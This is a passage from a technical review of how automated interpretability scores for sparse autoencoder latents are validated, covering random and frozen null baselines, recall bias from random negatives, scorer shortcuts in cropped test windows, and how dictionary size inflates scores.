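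Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The proposed reason is that language has sparse, meaningful units, such as the rare word "serendipitous", while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or correspond to any single symbol in the input. If so, a random network does well on text because much of the meaning is already in the tokens.

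*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clear gap between trained and randomly initialised language models without using an SAE. It scores features found in the raw entries of the activation vector, on a scale where chance is 0.5. Trained versions of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and randomly initialised versions between 0.60 and 0.68. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection, an explanation close to the toy model above. So the overlap that Heap and colleagues found between trained and random models is specific to a particular combination of SAEs, text and scoring test.

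### A dictionary that misses most of the features

In all these checks the network is random. A dictionary can also fail on a network that has plenty of structure, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this failure where they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each synthetic activation vector is a sum of the active ones:

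$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features were active. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, equal to the number of true features, and an L0 of 20, equal to the average number active. For each true feature, Korznikov and colleagues found the latent whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to it. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

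When all features were equally frequent, three of the four SAE architectures (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth architecture, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every token, recovered 99.9 percent of the features. So the features could be recovered from the data, and the other SAEs reconstructed the data some other way.

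In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more frequent than others. All four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all from the most frequent. Matryoshka recovered a few more moderately frequent features but missed some of the most frequent ones.

Reconstruction is a weak check here because an SAE could ignore the rarer half of the features and hardly increase its loss. Korznikov and colleagues drew the activation probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$, so the most frequent 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all activations, and the rarer half account for less than 1 percent.

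The test is harsh in one respect, because it crowds 20 active features into 100 dimensions. In the team's experiments on Gemma, a Google language model, 160 latents were active in 2,304 dimensions. The test's features also occur independently, unlike those of real text, although TopK again recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. None of this involves an auto-interp score, since synthetic vectors have no text to describe. The test shows that the measures researchers rely on to check reconstruction would not reveal that most features were missing.

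### Freezing parts of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues built three null baselines for real activations, where nobody knows the true features. Each is an SAE with one part held at or near random values while the rest trains normally.

- Frozen decoder: the direction of each latent stays at its random starting value.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
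- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine how strongly each latent responds to an activation vector stay random. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. For the auto-interp score, GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation for each of 200 latents and used it to classify 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts. With the BatchTopK architecture on layer 12 of Gemma, the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

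Two further tests don't rely on descriptions. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates texts with a certain property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how accurately that latent predicts the property. Causal editing, from the RAVEL benchmark, replaces some of the latent activations for one entity with those for another, for example "Paris" with "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others. These are the results for the same layer and architecture.

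| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract says that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against the SAEs' 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline equals the trained SAE on every measure. Over three random seeds, the trained SAEs were significantly better, though often by a small margin, in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

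The causal editing scores on the other two layers are also less striking than they look, because an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the chosen fact and 1 for preserving the rest. On Llama, the trained SAEs scored about 0.53, and one frozen-decoder SAE that explained none of the variance and probed at chance still scored 0.485. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs reached only 0.51. Because the trained SAEs barely beat doing nothing on these two layers, a baseline that nearly matches them there means little, and layer 12 is the only meaningful test.

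### How random is a decoder within cosine 0.8?

The soft-frozen decoder provides the most impressive results, so much depends on how random it really is. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees. If $s$ is a latent's starting direction, then at the limit its final direction is

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ can be any direction at right angles to $s$. Training chooses $u$ freely.

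Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. If a true feature is at right angles to $s$, the latent can use that feature as its $u$ and reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, nearly thirty times the typical random value. By a rough calculation, the closest of 73,728 random starting directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with a given feature, and a latent that starts there can reach about 0.67.

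Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent could align with an arbitrary feature is below $10^{-315}$, but this figure is for exact alignment. A soft-frozen latent will practically never point straight at a given feature, but it can point a good part of the way toward it, and the learned parts of many latents can add up while their random parts largely cancel.

The reconstruction results support this reading. With the same kind of random start, the frozen decoder explains 43 percent of the variance, the soft-frozen decoder 79 percent and the fully trained SAE 85 percent. Letting latents move up to 37 degrees thus recovers more than four fifths of the explained variance lost by freezing the decoder. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to a cosine similarity of 0.95, explained variance fell to 69 percent, while the scores for probing (0.64) and causal editing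 (0.68) fell less. Even at this limit, a latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its starting direction.

Both decoder baselines have a more basic problem as tests of the auto-interp score. The score depends on when a latent is active, which is determined by the encoder, and both baselines leave the encoder free to learn. A latent can therefore learn to respond to words for kindness while its decoder direction stays close to random. A score of 0.88 for such a latent may be accurate, but it does show that an auto-interp score doesn't guarantee anything about the direction the latent writes back into the network.

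Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because training seemed to move directions very little. After 5 percent of the training steps, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, against a final 0.86, with most of its decoder directions still near their starting points. They call this lazy training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide evidence that training can move directions further. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different random seeds and counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Unrelated random directions almost never come that close, so training must have moved most of these latents towards something common to all the runs.

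### What the frozen encoder shows

The frozen encoder is the fairest null baseline for the auto-interp score, because it randomises what the score measures. Its latents did much worse than the trained ones. Roughly 30 percent scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Evidently, the score can be used to distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones when comparing whole dictionaries.

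About 60 of the 200 latents (30 percent) scored above 0.7, which is too many to explain by luck. If a scorer guessed at random on 100 texts, its score would have a standard deviation of 0.05, so 0.7 is four standard deviations above chance.

A likely reason is that the activations still come from a trained network. With 160 of 73,728 latents active at a time, an average latent is active on about 0.2 percent of tokens. These are the tokens whose activation vectors extend furthest in the latent's random direction. If Gemma places related words close together, these tokens will often be related too, giving the latent a theme that comes from Gemma's training rather than the SAE's. A researcher who kept only the latents above 0.7 would therefore keep some whose random directions happened to pick out related tokens, and could not identify them from their scores.

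### A bad metric, or a real but trivial structure?

The latent for "small" in the random Pythia model is active on the word "small", so an explanation that mentions the word predicts the latent's activations correctly and rightly scores high. Heap and colleagues concede that an SAE might be interpreting a random network faithfully, since preserving the sparse structure of the input is a simple form of computation. On this view, the score does measure how well a description predicts activations, but a high average is not evidence that the network has learned something worth describing.

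That defence works better for token-level latents than for the explanation given for "Stark", which is about authority and would mislead anyone who relied on it. It also does little to reassure users of the score, most of whom study networks to find out what training has added to them. A measure that gives similar results for trained and untrained networks is insensitive to what these users care about, even if each score is accurate.

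Neither team selected or trained anything to raise a score, so their experiments don't show whether selecting or training for high scores would drive out learned features. Other findings are mixed. In the trained Pythia model, latents tied to few tokens tend to score somewhat higher, so selecting by score would favour them. In GPT-2, however, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that reappear across seeds tend to have higher detection scores than those that don't, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. The reproducible latents also mattered far more for reconstruction and next-token prediction, so choosing latents by detection score there would probably have improved the selection.

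### Null baselines as a protocol

Korznikov and colleagues propose their three baselines as a routine check for new SAE architectures. A researcher trains the baselines and the new SAE on the same data with the same settings, using several seeds if possible. The researcher then evaluates them on every measure used to support the claim that the SAE's features are meaningful, and compares the SAE with the baselines on each measure separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

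The right null model depends on the claim. A random network tests whether a result requires anything the network learned. A frozen encoder tests whether the result requires learned activation patterns, and a frozen decoder tests whether it requires learned directions. An SAE could outscore one of these nulls but not another. Such checks are also needed outside language models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that the MonoSemanticity Score for image models barely separates trained SAEs from untrained ones.

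Researchers have begun to apply similar checks to their own results, with different outcomes. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match entries between collections, including biomedical ones, and compared the SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity. Before running the comparison, the researchers decided how often the SAE would have to outperform the random dictionary for their main claim to stand. On the biomedical tasks, the SAE's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct match always comes first, was 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random dictionary's.

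*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) had the opposite result. Its method uses an SAE to detect changes in a model's activations from fine-tuning, but a random dictionary detected them too. The paper therefore withdraws any claim about trained SAE features and keeps the detector. Naming the latents that changed still requires the trained SAE, and the random dictionary cannot be used to test whether those names are right.

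## Why do simple features and vague explanations pass the test?

In an auto-interp test, the scorer sees only a small set of texts that the pipeline has chosen, cropped and sometimes marked. An explanation only has to separate the activating texts in that set from the others, which is often much easier than describing exactly what the latent responds to. This is partly why latents for single words score well even in a random network, and why explanations that are far too broad can score well in a trained one.

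### Random negatives are easy

Most tests draw their non-activating texts at random from the corpus. An explanation can then score almost perfectly and still have the kind of low precision found in the earlier worked example. Suppose a latent is again active on one text in 1,000, and its explanation fits all of those texts and 2 percent of the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating texts that the scorer judges correctly and the share of non-activating texts that it judges correctly, so here it is (1.00 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.99. But in a corpus of 100,000 texts, the explanation fits the 100 activating texts and 1,998 others, so its precision is 100 / 2,098, or about 5 percent.

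The two numbers differ so much because only one of them depends on how rare the latent is. If $\pi$ is the share of texts that activate the latent, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of other texts that the explanation wrongly fits, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{r + (1-f)}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

A percentage point of $r$ and a percentage point of $f$ count equally towards balanced accuracy. But in the corpus of 100,000 texts, a percentage point of $r$ is one text, while a percentage point of $f$ is 999.

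This matters most when two explanations compete. For EleutherAI's latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a broad explanation mentions only "stop", and a specific one also mentions the contractions. Suppose the scorer wrongly rejects 5 percent of the activating texts when it uses the specific explanation, because that explanation is harder to apply. In the last column, texts that contain "stop" without a contraction before it replace half of the random negatives. Suppose also that the scorer rejects nearly all of these texts when it has the specific explanation.

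| Explanation | Recall | Other texts wrongly fitted | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Precision in the corpus | Balanced accuracy, harder negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.00 | 2% | 0.99 | 5% | 0.75 |
| Specific | 0.95 | 0.01% | 0.975 | 90% | 0.975 |

With random negatives, the broad explanation scores higher, although 95 percent of the texts it picks out in the corpus are false positives. This is recall bias, meaning that missed cases lower an explanation's score much more than wrongly included ones do.

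EleutherAI described the bias in 2024. A simulator that marked "stop" wherever it occurred would still get a high correlation, and detection and fuzzing have a similar weakness. The problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because their latents activate less often and become more specific. To address this, the group tried negative examples that activate a neighbouring latent, one with a similar decoder direction. It left the results in an appendix because the method did not fully account for texts that activate both latents. It also asked a language model to write ten texts from each explanation and checked whether they activated the latent. For a significant fraction of the explanations they did not, because either the explanation left out essential context or the model wrote poor examples.

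Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also object that explanations tend to be too broad. They choose negative sentences that are similar to the activating ones, and report that these falsify explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They also have the explainer build explanations from separate components and refine them step by step, so that a latent with several meanings doesn't have to get a single vague description.

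Random negatives lower the scores of very vague explanations. An explanation that fits 40 percent of all texts loses 0.2 in balanced accuracy. Paulo and colleagues report a detection score of only 0.63 for an explanation about verbs of necessity, ability, preparedness or opportunity, often in a context of action or decisions. Explanations that fit a few percent of ordinary text benefit most from random negatives. In a test with ten random negatives, an explanation that fits 2 percent of other texts makes no mistake on them 82 percent of the time.

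### Explanations from the strongest activations

The texts given to the explainer can also mislead it. Researchers often use the texts that activate a latent most strongly, because the pattern is usually clearest there. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early study of this problem in an older Google language model. According to Chen's summary in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), it found that explanations depend on the data in which researchers look for the top activations. A recent example is the Pythia latent that seemed to be about disease on general text and about computer viruses on GitHub code.

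Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing these texts on more than 500 latents. Explanations written from the strongest activations were concise and specific, and they were better at ruling out non-activating texts, but they often failed on weaker activations. Explanations written from the whole range of activations did better on weaker activations and got higher average scores on both fuzzing and detection, but some were too broad to capture anything meaningful.

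A test can miss either fault, depending on which examples it uses. If the test also uses only the strongest activations, a narrow explanation scores well because the cases it misses are not in the test. If the test covers the whole range of activations but draws its negatives at random, a broad explanation scores well. EleutherAI points out that scores should rise when the explainer's examples and the test's examples come from the same distribution. A researcher who tunes the choice of examples to raise the score is therefore partly matching the explainer to the test, and the explanations may not describe the latent any better on other texts. OpenAI similarly acknowledged that even a high-scoring explanation of a neuron could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

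### One token is often enough

A latent that responds to one word is about the easiest kind to score, because the scorer can look for the word and hardly needs to interpret the text. A latent that responds to irony, or to the topic of a whole document, requires judgement, and the evidence may lie outside the text shown. Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer passages of 32 tokens and expected their pipeline to do poorly on latents that depend on longer contexts. Such a latent may score low because the passages are short, even if it represents a clear feature.

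An explanation that names a single token passes fuzzing even more easily. Pipelines usually make the wrongly marked texts by marking tokens at random, so a typical negative has a mark on an unrelated word. A scorer can reject that negative if the explanation names the right token, even if the latent is active on that token only in certain contexts. For example, the explanation about linking verbs scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend running both tests for this reason. EleutherAI suggests two harder kinds of negative. One replaces the active token with a synonym that does not activate the latent, and the other keeps the token but rewrites the words around it.

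Random marks can be hard for some scorers to detect, though. When EleutherAI inspected latents by hand in 2024, its scorer did badly at recognising the wrongly marked texts, and the group suspected the task was too hard for the model. A low fuzzing score could therefore be due to a weak scorer, while a shallow explanation could still score highly.

The random Pythia networks scored high mostly because of latents tied to a few tokens. Latents in trained networks can also be simpler than their labels suggest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examined latents that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on reasoning text than on other text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45 and 90 percent of these candidates became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning.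 For the remaining candidates, the researchers used a language model to help find texts without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrases of reasoning that no longer activated them. The researchers had not selected these latents by auto-interp score, but the mistake has the same source. If the negative examples differ from the positive ones in vocabulary as well as in reasoning, a latent that responds only to the vocabulary passes the test.

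Researchers can screen for latents that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. EleutherAI first finds latents for which 20 or fewer distinct tokens account for the top 80 percent of activations. It then places each of these tokens among 19 random ones and checks whether the latent is still active. If it is, the context doesn't matter. In a sample of 1,000 GPT-2 latents, a substantial share of those in the earlier layers were of this type. These latents aren't faulty, and a label that names the tokens describes them correctly, but a researcher who picks latents by score will probably collect too many of them.

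A single score also doesn't show what went wrong. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that researchers use to sort latents by the source of the failure. Two categories are for explanations that miss a shared context, such as a topic or tone, and explanations that miss a surface pattern, such as a common word ending. Others are for faults in the SAE itself, such as a latent whose activating texts have nothing in common. The system uses three explainers and three scores for each latent, and treats agreement among them as a sign of reliability. People label a small number of latents and a classifier extends the labels to the rest, which let three experts work through a set of 16,384. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share a bias. Three models that read the same short passages could all miss the same context.

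### Many latents, one label

An explanation can fit its latent perfectly and also fit dozens of others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* found only 235 distinct labels in a public collection of 722 that people wrote for latents in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The most common label, "plural nouns", covers 101 latents in 18 layers. Some of the annotators' notes on these latents are more specific and mention algebra, scientific writing or several languages.

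The paper measures the ambiguity in bits. It takes $\log_2 722 = 9.50$ bits to single out one latent among 722. If $n_a$ latents share the label $a$, then a reader who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to find the right one. The average over all $N = 722$ latents is

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a = 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

The labels therefore supply 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70 percent. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven equally likely latents.

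These figures are inflated because the labels are not from a random sample of a dictionary's latents. They come from Sparse Feature Circuits, a project that traced which latents a model uses in particular tasks. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels, which together cover 307 latents, concern grammatical number, such as "plural subjects" or "promotes singular verbs". Their wording suggests that many of the tasks tested whether verbs agree with their subjects. Latents chosen because they help with one grammatical task will naturally have similar labels.

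Removing those thirteen labels leaves 415 latents with 222 labels. About 69 percent still share a label, compared with 82 percent before. The remaining ambiguity falls from 2.85 bits to about 1.2, or from a choice among seven latents to a choice among two or three. So shared labels are common even outside grammatical number, but the very large groups come mostly from it. These figures are approximate because the paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. It lists 470 latents from one model and 277 from the other, which make 746 after subtracting one duplicate.

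The count also relies on the label alone, but in practice a researcher knows which layer and component a latent comes from. The 101 "plural nouns" latents are spread over 18 combinations of layer and component, about 5.6 in each on average, so the label is still not enough to identify one of them.

*Descriptive Collision* offers a proof for its Goodhart claim, but the proof supports a weaker claim than a drift towards broad labels. Two latents get the same detection score if they are active on exactly the same test texts and have the same explanation. The score therefore doesn't reward an explainer for telling the two apart, but it also doesn't reward a vague label over an equally accurate specific one. The pressure towards vague labels must have another source. Recall bias is a plausible one, since the broad explanation for "stop" scored higher than the specific one. Broad labels may also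 be easier for scorers to apply.

The paper also predicts that machine-written labels will collide more often than human ones, but leaves this for others to measure. Its method would be hard to apply unchanged, because it counts only labels that match word for word. The human labels average three words, while the machine-written labels printed by Paulo and colleagues often run to 20 or more. Two labels that long would rarely be identical even if they meant the same thing, so a fair comparison would have to match labels by meaning.

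As a remedy the paper proposes discrimination scoring, which tests whether an explanation separates a latent from the latents most like it:

1. For a latent $f$, find the $k$ latents that are most often active on the same texts. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is.
2. For each of these neighbours $g$, draw $m$ pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates $f$ but not $g$, and the other activates $g$ but not $f$.
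3. Give the scorer the explanation of $f$ and ask how likely each text is to activate the latent.
4. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates $f$ gets the higher probability.

The explanation "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against a neighbour that also responds to plural nouns, even if it did well in an ordinary detection test. The paper reports no results for this procedure, but estimates that using eight neighbours with four pairs each would take about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score.

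A low discrimination score may come from a flaw in the dictionary rather than in the explainer. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of latents that split one concept arbitrarily, such as two that each respond to some mathematical terms with no discernible difference between the two sets. No accurate short explanation could separate them. The low score would be useful for finding such flaws, but training an explainer to raise it would push the explainer to invent a distinction.

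The paper's lower-compute alternative divides the detection score by the number of latents that share the label, so "plural nouns" would lose 99 percent of its score. This correction would be a very poor target because an explainer could avoid the whole penalty by adding a different meaningless word to each label.

### Scoring texts without reading the explanation

A scorer can sometimes pass the test without using the explanation. Chen studied scores on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and test results for SAE latents. The site had results from 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 random latents from GPT-2 small. Each activating text in these runs is a 17-token window cut around the latent's strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3 percent of the texts. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked, ignoring the explanation and the words, reached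 a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.

The number of marks also reveals which texts are activating. In activating texts, the pipeline marks only tokens with at least 0.3 of the maximum activation, but it sets the number of marks in the negatives by counting every active token. Activating texts therefore have 1.9 marks on average, and negatives have 3.6. Chen found similar cues in other public data. The first three rows of the table give balanced accuracy, and the last gives the correlation between predicted and real activations.

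| Data | Rule that ignores the explanation | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2, 500 latents | Yes if the centre token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2, 500 latents | Uses only the number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma, 12 latents | Uses only the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL, 400 neurons | Predicts activity on the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

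The last rule works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. GPT-4 was not given that order when it made its predictions, so it can't have used the cue. The current version of EleutherAI's pipeline always marks the same position in negatives, and a rule based on that position reaches 0.978. The pipeline also reuses a random seed, so 10 of the 50 activating texts in each test had already been shown to the explainer. The windows in the SAEBench test are centred too, but they carry no marks, so rules about marks do not apply.

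The centre rule's score of 0.979 depends on a reconstruction of which tokens were marked. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version the site had run. If the marks in the negatives fell at random positions instead, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The rule based on the number of marks does not depend on those positions, so its score of 0.969 is more reliable.

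Scorers may not use a cue just because it is in the data. The language models usually answered correctly on the few texts where the centre rule fails. They accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating texts with no mark at the centre and rejected all 5 negatives with a mark there. Their accuracy did tend to be higher on latents where the number of marks was more informative, but that could also be because some latents have sharper activation patterns than others.

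Chen then tested whether the cropping changes which latents look best, using simulation on 49 latents with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Jev scored each latent on Neuronpedia's windows and on 64-token windows cut from ordinary web text, with the strongest activation at a random position. The average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's windows and 0.331 on the web text, where 44 latents scored lower. But the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, and under the rule Chen had fixed beforehand, the test did not show that the cue reorders latents. With 49 latents and one scorer, the test could have missed a partial reordering. The drop in the average could also have other causes, because the two sets differ in length and in their share of non-activating texts.

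Jev did use the explanations, since its score on the web text dropped from 0.331 to 0.013 when each latent got another latent's explanation. Chen recommends this control and a comparison with the best rule that ignores the explanation. A high score is weak evidence about the explanation if it doesn't drop when explanations are swapped and doesn't beat that rule.

Chen trained a small model on the flawed data, Neuronpedia's windows for 360 latents, to predict which tokens activate a latent. It scored 0.526 on 100 other latents from the same source but only 0.193 on the web text, a loss of 63 percent. Jev, which had no such training, lost 31 percent. The same small model trained without any explanations still reached 0.438 on Neuronpedia's windows, 83 percent of the full model's score, so most of what the model learned there evidently did not require the explanations. This comes close to a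 direct demonstration of a Goodhart effect, because training raised a score mainly through regularities in the test data. However, only the scorer was trained, so the experiment does not show what would happen to explanations under the same pressure.

### Choosing and training explanations by score

The simplest way to put explanations under that pressure is best-of-$k$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $k$ explanations of a latent. Some of the winner's lead is luck, as it is when latents are selected. Chen compared 105 existing explanations of the 49 latents, about two for each, and found that in 25 to 31 percent of cases, different explanations scored higher on two halves of the same set of texts. Testing every candidate on the same texts reduces this luck, because an easy set then raises all their scores, and longer tests reduce it further.

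Recall bias persists in longer tests, and its effect becomes more certain. Suppose the broad and specific explanations of the "stop" latent are compared on random negatives, with the error rates given earlier and independent errors. With 10 activating and 10 non-activating texts, the broad explanation wins about 34 percent of the time, loses 11 percent, and ties otherwise. With 100 texts of each kind, it wins about 84 percent of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always wins. A researcher who follows the usual advice to add more texts when scores are noisy would therefore choose the worse explanation more often.

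A researcher can also collect winning explanations for thousands of latents and fine-tune the explainer to write similar ones at the first attempt. The explainer then learns what the winners have in common. This includes real quality, such as naming the right pattern, but also any habit that raises the score, such as leaving out the context of a word. It learns little from a lucky match between one explanation and one set of texts, because that match does not recur in other latents. Training on winners can therefore remove much of the luck from selection while keeping the test's bias.

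In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small explainer model, with 8 billion parameters, and released its descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that the descriptions are similar in quality to a human expert's on automated metrics. That comparison would not reveal faults that the metrics don't measure. EleutherAI similarly noted that people who write explanations are not always trying to score well on fuzzing and detection, and that the explanations people find good might need different tests. The group nevertheless proposed helping an explainer improve its score by showing it its earlier explanations, their scores and new examples.

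More recent explainers rely less on sampled texts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) call explanations inferred from observed behaviour superficial. They insert a latent's decoder direction into a language model's activations and fine-tune the later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can explain latents it has not seen, including some from other SAEs, without searching for activating texts, so an unlucky sample can't skew its explanations. It could still reproduce the style of the explanations it was trained on, which would probably be too broad if they came from a pipeline with recall bias.

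*SAEExplainer* (2026) addresses broad explanations more directly. It trains an explainer with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs, guided here by the latent's activations. The researchers test an explanation by having a language model write texts from it and measuring how strongly those texts activate the latent. In one case, Neuronpedia described a latent as web development instructions, and texts written from that description did not activate it at all. The trained explainer named the programming language Dart and some of its code objects, and texts written from this explanation activated the latent strongly. In both published case studies, texts generated from the trained explainer's explanations produced stronger activations than any of the texts on Neuronpedia.

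This test has the opposite bias to detection with random negatives. An explanation scores well if the texts written from it activate the latent, even if it leaves out most of the other texts that do. EleutherAI recognized this risk in its "stop" example, where a model might write only sentences with "don't" and never try "won't". Activations above the natural maximum may mean that the explanation identifies exactly what the latent responds to, or that the generated texts contain more triggers than ordinary writing does. Training an explainer on this measure alone may make its explanations too narrow, and noticing this would require a detection test on texts from the whole range of activations.

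An explainer trained on fuzzing scores might learn the cruder shortcut of saying in every explanation that the active token is usually in the middle of the passage. This is true of Neuronpedia's windows and would help a scorer that used the information. Chen warns that such cues could be used to inflate scores. The published experiments on trained explainers do not report this behaviour, but comparing scores on centred windows with scores on windows cut at random positions would detect it.

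## What happens when dictionary size and sparsity are tuned?

A researcher can also raise an SAE's average auto-interp score by changing the dictionary instead of the explanations. The easiest settings to change are the number of latents and the number active on each token. Scores tend to be higher when there are more latents or when fewer are active on each token. Both changes have drawbacks that the scores barely reflect.

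### Why narrower latents are easier to describe

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower latents often replace one that responds to something general. For example, a latent for algebra and another for geometry may replace a latent for mathematics. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma models. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L".

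To find such splits, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise a token's first letter from one latent, then from two, and so on. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall, and counted an extra latent as part of a split feature if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. The second latent made a clear difference for "L" but almost none for "N". They don't regard these splits as a fault, since both halves are easy to identify and either the split or the unsplit version may be more useful for a given purpose.

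Splitting a latent into narrower ones makes explanation easier. The explainer is given only a few dozen examples of a latent. If the latent responds to all of mathematics, the examples may include a proof, a price calculation and an exam question, and the explanation may miss kinds of mathematics that were not sampled. If the latent responds only to algebra, the examples resemble one another, and so do the test texts. Scoring is easier too, because a narrow explanation fits very few random texts. Both advantages can arise even if the narrower latent is no better an account of what the network computes.

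Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE architectures with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and the average score generally increased with dictionary size in all seven. In Gemma Scope, it kept increasing up to a million latents. The researchers take this as a sign that individual latents become more interpretable, but they did not test what caused the increase.

The infinitely wide SAE that Karvonen and colleagues describe is the limiting case of splitting. With one latent per activation vector, each latent would be active at only one position in one text, or wherever exactly the same words had come before. Its explanation could quote the passage, which any scorer could distinguish from a random text, but the full set of explanations would then be a copy of the corpus.

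Real pipelines could not score such latents, because they need several activating texts per latent. A less extreme dictionary, with one latent for each token in the vocabulary, would avoid that problem. Most of its latents would have plenty of activating texts and an exact one-word explanation, so the average score would be close to perfect with an L0 of 1. The dictionary would still miss everything the network represents about a token's context.

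### Latents that miss similar texts

A latent can be easy to describe and still fail to activate on much of the text its description covers. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure this by a latent's sensitivity, the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that activate it.

1. They collect 15 short passages that activate the latent, ten of them from its strongest activations. Each passage contains the active token and ten tokens on either side.
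2. They show the passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new texts that share whatever the passages have in common.
3. They run the new texts through the network. The sensitivity is the share of them that activate the latent.

The language model is not given an explanation of the latent, so a bad explanation cannot make a good latent look insensitive. In early trials, adding automated explanations made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues attributed this to overly general explanations, as one would expect if the usual tests favour broad ones.

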